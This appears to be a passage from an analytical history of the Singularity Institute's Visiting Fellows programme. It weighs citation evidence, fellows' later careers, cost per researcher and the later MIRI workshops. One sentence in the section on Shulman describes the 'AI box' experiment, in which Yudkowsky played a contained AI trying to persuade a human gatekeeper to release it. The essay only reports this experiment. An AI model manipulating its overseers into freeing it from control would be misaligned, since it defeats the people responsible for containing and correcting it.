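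Some of the papers also have two titles. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter appears in the book as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", but MIRI announced and distributes it as "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". Yudkowsky's 2011 conference paper has a similar problem. An index that treats a paper's two titles as separate works will undercount its citations.

Even a perfect citation count would not show where people had read the text. MIRI linked to free copies of three of its four chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*. A scholar could read one of these and then cite Springer, which would make it look as if the publisher had reached that reader. A count also doesn't separate citations by outsiders from citations by people close to MIRI. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the 2009 paper by Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton on machine ethics, along with a LessWrong post by Muehlhauser himself, and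 both citations would add to the totals without adding a new reader.

The editors' collection of comments on *Singularity Hypotheses* provides better evidence of new readers. Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College, called the book timely. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who had worked on AI since around 1970, recommended it in 2016 to AI researchers and the general public. Neither is likely to have read LessWrong because someone asked him to. But Winograd was more interested in the fact that so many serious people cared about the singularity than in their arguments for or against it.

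## Whether the programme supplied lasting researchers

The institute wanted the Visiting Fellows to write papers, but it also hoped that some of them would keep working on AI risk after they left the house. The programme succeeded with a fellow if that person later did substantial research on the subject and would not have done so without the fellowship. For fellows with public careers, job titles and publication lists can show whether they did the research. Whether they would have done it anyway is mostly guesswork.

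### Tracing the fellows

Fifteen fellows came in summer 2009, and the institute put their biographies on its website. Later fellows are harder to count because they came at different times and stayed from a week to many months. If ten people lived in the house at a time from December 2009 to March 2011, and each stayed two months, about eighty passed through. If long-term residents took half the places, the number is about 45. Including the first summer's fellows, the total was probably between 50 and 100.

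Only a few Visiting Fellows have careers that are easy to follow. Helm was probably a Visiting Fellow, since he was taking over the house's computers from Blume in spring 2010.

| Fellow | When | Earlier work on AI risk | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter de Blanc | 2009 | Uncertain | Research Fellow at the institute by February 2011 |
| Mike Blume | Summer 2009 to at least spring 2010 | None known; doctoral student in physics | Software; donor to the institute |
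| Kaj Sotala | From April 2010 | Conference talk in July 2009 | Research Associate, then Research Fellow from late 2012 |
| Louie Helm | By spring 2010 | Uncertain | Director of Development from 2011; co-wrote one chapter |
| János Kramár | By October 2010 | Uncertain | Research on interpreting AI systems at Google DeepMind |
| Luke Muehlhauser | From April 2011 | Wide reading in machine ethics | Researcher, then executive director until 2015 |
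| Roman Yampolskiy | By 2012 | Uncertain | University computer scientist who publishes on AI safety |

De Blanc, Sotala and Muehlhauser became researchers at the institute, while Yampolskiy and Kramár did research on AI safety elsewhere. None of the seven appears to have joined FHI's staff. The five researchers would be at least 5 to 10 per cent of all the fellows, since others may have entered the field without mentioning the fellowship in their biographies. As of October 2026, it is uncertain what most of the first summer's fifteen fellows did afterwards.

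De Blanc at first progressed as the institute must have hoped. In 2009 he wrote a mathematical paper on expected utility in an idealised AI, and *SIAI* lists him as a Visiting Fellow. By February 2011, according to Karnofsky's interview notes (2011), he was a Research Fellow and had submitted a paper to a conference on artificial general intelligence at Google. The institute's strategic plan that August listed his 2009 paper among its "foundational publications". But he does not appear in the institute's peer-reviewed publications up to 2012, so he may not have stayed in research for long.

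### Two fellows who joined the staff

Kaj Sotala was certainly a Visiting Fellow. In the comments under *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, someone who had been a Visiting Fellow since early April 2010 linked to a travel diary about life there, the same diary in which Sotala interviewed Blume.

He had spoken about AI risk at the conference in Bellaterra nine months before he arrived, so the fellowship did not introduce him to the subject. It may have helped him to continue, and he joined the staff about two and a half years after arriving. He became a lasting researcher, but he might have become one without the fellowship.

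Muehlhauser rose much faster. In his video, he said he had gone from intern to researcher to executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute. As an intern he spent over a hundred hours with everyone in the organisation, writing its strategic plan. In November 2011, when he had been a paid researcher for only about three months, the institute made him director because Vassar was giving up his salary to start a personalised medicine company.

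A LessWrong user asked whether it would look bad to have a director who had recently been an intern. Muehlhauser was not worried and said the institute put people where they could do the most good, however long they had been there.

Luke Muehlhauser's promotion to director is poor evidence that the fellowship produced researchers. He arrived after the organised programme had ended, and he had already read most of the machine ethics literature. He kept co-writing papers as director, but the institute had mainly gained a manager. In 2015 he left for Open Philanthropy.

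However, Helm had persuaded Muehlhauser to apply. If Helm was a Visiting Fellow, the programme deserves some credit for Muehlhauser. This kind of influence is easy to miss when counting only what fellows did themselves.

Another volunteer, Amy Willey, had risen even faster. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, she began as an intern in September 2009 and discovered the theft from the institute that November. The institute made her Chief Compliance Officer in December and Chief Operating Officer the following April, seven months after she started. Both promotions suggest that the institute was good at noticing capable volunteers. But it had only four full-time employees in February 2011, so a capable person had few others ahead of them.

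### Shulman and Salamon

Shulman and Salamon should not count as products of the programme, although they wrote or co-wrote many of the institute's papers from those years and counting them would make the programme look much better. In August 2005, four years before the first Visiting Fellows arrived, Shulman took part in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer and tried to persuade Shulman, the gatekeeper, to let it out.

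Shulman's job title is less certain than his early involvement. Muehlhauser said that the institute hired Shulman as a researcher in late summer 2011, after extensive volunteer work that included several papers. Karnofsky's notes from February 2011 list salaries but none for Shulman. Both sources cast doubt on descriptions of him as a paid Research Fellow in 2009, and the machine ethics paper may have correctly listed him as a Visiting Fellow. The programme did not bring him into the field, whichever title he held.

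Salamon was already a Research Fellow in 2009, when she was choosing the Visiting Fellows. She wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* that working with the group had "transformed my world" and felt like learning to think. The summer may well have made her a better researcher, but she wrote this while advertising the programme.

### The missing comparison group

Salamon had asked for applicants who cared passionately about existential risk, and such people were more likely than most to end up working on it whether or not they became fellows. Several people, including the Research Associates Daniel Dewey and Joshua Fox, entered the field without having been fellows, as far as is known.

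Tracing the fellows also introduces survivorship bias, because the successful ones, such as those who wrote papers, are easier to find. A fellow who edited a website for a month and went back to an old job may have left no public trace. The known cases therefore make the programme look more like a research school than it probably was.

The best comparison would have been with people whom Salamon accepted but who could not come, since she had judged them equally promising. Suppose that $N$ people were fellows, that a share $p_1$ of them became researchers, and that a share $p_0$ would have done so anyway. The number of researchers the programme added is

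$$N(p_1 - p_0)$$

With 60 fellows and five researchers, the share of fellows who became researchers, $p_1$, is about 8 per cent. If the share who would have become researchers anyway, $p_0$, was 5 per cent, the programme added two. If all five would have become researchers anyway, it added none. Nobody seems to have estimated $p_0$, and with so few researchers, a different outcome in one case would change the answer a great deal.

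The cost per researcher depends on the same unknown. At $15,000 a month, the 22 months from June 2009 to March 2011 would have cost $330,000, or $66,000 per researcher if there were five and $165,000 if there were two. For comparison, the institute was paying Salamon about $36,000 a year and Yudkowsky $80,000. The real cost was probably lower, since an organiser answering applicants' questions on LessWrong estimated about $1,000 per fellow per month, including flights.

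The institute's supporters noticed that results were hard to check. *SIAI* asked how donors would verify the value of the institute's core research in coming years. It also reproduced a list of nine entries headed "Papers and talks from SIAI fellows produced in 2009". The list includes talks by Yudkowsky and Goertzel, who were not Visiting Fellows. Only three entries certainly have a Visiting Fellow as an author, so a donor could easily have given the programme too much credit.

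When the institute advertised its week-long rationality camp in 2011, the organisers wrote in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* that the old fellowship had shown such ventures could be fruitful, but they gave no figures to support this. They surveyed the camp's participants anonymously at the end, telling them that accurate answers would help more than positive ones. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* reports that participants, asked from zero to ten whether they were glad they had come, gave a median answer of 10. Asked whether their lives would go significantly differently because of the camp, they gave a median of 7.5 and a mean of 6.9.

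This was more measurement than the fellowship seems to have had, but the second question asked people to predict their own future just after an enjoyable week. The institute would have learned more by asking them a year later what work they were doing, though it would also have needed to ask applicants who had not attended.

### Donors, friends and blog posts

The fellowship may also have brought the institute supporters who never became researchers. Blume, who had planned to pay for interns out of a programmer's salary, became a donor. The institute's news page carrying MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2011) names him and Helm among 19 backers who put up $125,000 to match others' donations in a fundraising drive that summer. The institute met the target two days early.

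This supports the staff's claim that fellows brought in money, though the institute did not say how much each backer gave. But people also became donors without living in the house. Emil Gilliam, whose criticism Yudkowsky had dismissed years earlier, was another backer. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction was responsible for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the same drive. It had also brought the institute several valuable people without the expense of renting a house for them.

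Some fellows took home knowledge and friends. One from 2009 recommended the programme because it had left him understanding what was going on in the field "rather than just guessing". The visitor who came for two weeks wrote a LessWrong post and a wiki entry during his stay, because people in the house treated such writing as worthwhile. He planned to succeed in a field he enjoyed and donate some of his earnings to reducing existential risk. By the institute's own values, he might do as much good as a researcher, but a count of researchers would not include him.

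The staff also told Karnofsky, as a sign of outside approval, that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another. This was an odd success for an institute that would not publish anything useful for building AGI, since a friend at Google might make the team more careful but might also help it build AGI sooner.

Muehlhauser later listed improvements, including research papers and better management, that had cost the institute less than renting apartments in downtown Berkeley for the later fellows. He compared only the costs, but he evidently thought the institute could have spent some of the rent money better.

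### Research Associates and the search for mathematicians

The Singularity Institute launched the Research Associates programme in 2010 or the first half of 2011. Unlike Visiting Fellows, who had to move to California and might spend their stay on a website or a grant application, associates contributed research from where they already lived. In August 2011 the institute planned to choose researchers in AI, decision theory and related subjects as its next four to eight associates, instead of taking promising people from any background. It thought it could afford them even if donations did not grow.

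This suited an institute with too few people able to write papers, and one associate, Sotala, later joined the staff. But it is even harder to credit the institute with the associates' careers than with the fellows', because it chose associates who were already doing research. The institute gave them an affiliation and colleagues, and could count their papers as its own.

The plan mentions visiting fellows only in a line about giving them and new staff a proper orientation. To find researchers, the institute now wanted to get to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and to visit universities, the Math Olympiad and TopCoder, a programming competition. If fundraising grew by $500,000 and stayed at that level, the institute would also run a two-week summer programme. This would be for people who had qualified to train for the American mathematics or computing olympiad teams, or had done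 about as well elsewhere, such as by placing in the top 50 of the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates.

Participants would learn about decision theory and anthropics, then try some research. The institute hoped for useful work and perhaps a future colleague. It also considered prizes for solving important problems and places for professors on sabbatical.

In May 2010 Salamon listed "a tendency to win math competitions" among the traits she wanted in a fellow. A LessWrong reader who had taught high school students mathematics and scientific thinking replied that those who were good at competitions but not much else often tackled only problems they were confident they could solve. This was a serious worry for Friendly AI, where it was often unclear what a solution would look like. Letting participants try research was a sensible answer, because the institute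 could see how they coped before offering anyone a job.

### The workshops and the hires of 2014

The institute held its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection from 11 to 18 November 2012. "Reflection" means a system's reasoning about itself, such as whether an AI can trust a rewritten version of its own program. A second workshop followed in April 2013, and by May 2014 the institute had reached its seventh.

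Fellows had chosen their own projects from a long list, but workshop participants worked together on particular mathematical problems. MIRI could see within about a week who made progress. It was also looking for a narrower group of people, those who could do advanced mathematics or theoretical computer science. It had little use for the marketing, web design and legal skills that Salamon had once welcomed.

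In March 2014 MIRI hired several researchers, including Nate Soares, a former Google employee who had attended a workshop. Someone asked him why he did not stay at Google and donate much of his salary. Blume had faced a similar choice and had decided to earn and donate. About a year later, Soares reported that he had since written twelve papers, nine of them as the main author, and had compiled MIRI's technical research agenda. Benya Fallenstein, whose paper with Ramana Kumar impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewer, also joined the staff through the workshops.

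On this evidence, the workshops were better than the fellowship at finding people to do technical research. The *Timeline* calls the fellowship "a key method of recruitment for future MIRI researchers", which fits Muehlhauser and Sotala but not the hires of 2014. The comparison with the workshops is not quite fair to the fellowship, because by 2012 LessWrong had more readers and the institute had begun to write down its open problems clearly enough for a visitor to work on them. It could not have offered fellows the same agenda in 2009. The workshops also had no comparison group, and Soares might have joined MIRI without attending a workshop.

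MIRI later went back to longer stays. In July 2015 it ran a Summer Fellows Program of nearly three weeks with the Center for Applied Rationality, the separate organisation that had taken over rationality training. The *Timeline* describes the programme as "relatively successful" in recruiting staff. By 2019 it was a two-week retreat for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers, who applied months in advance and had to pass an interview. They still got free food and lodging, but spent several days on research with MIRI's staff.
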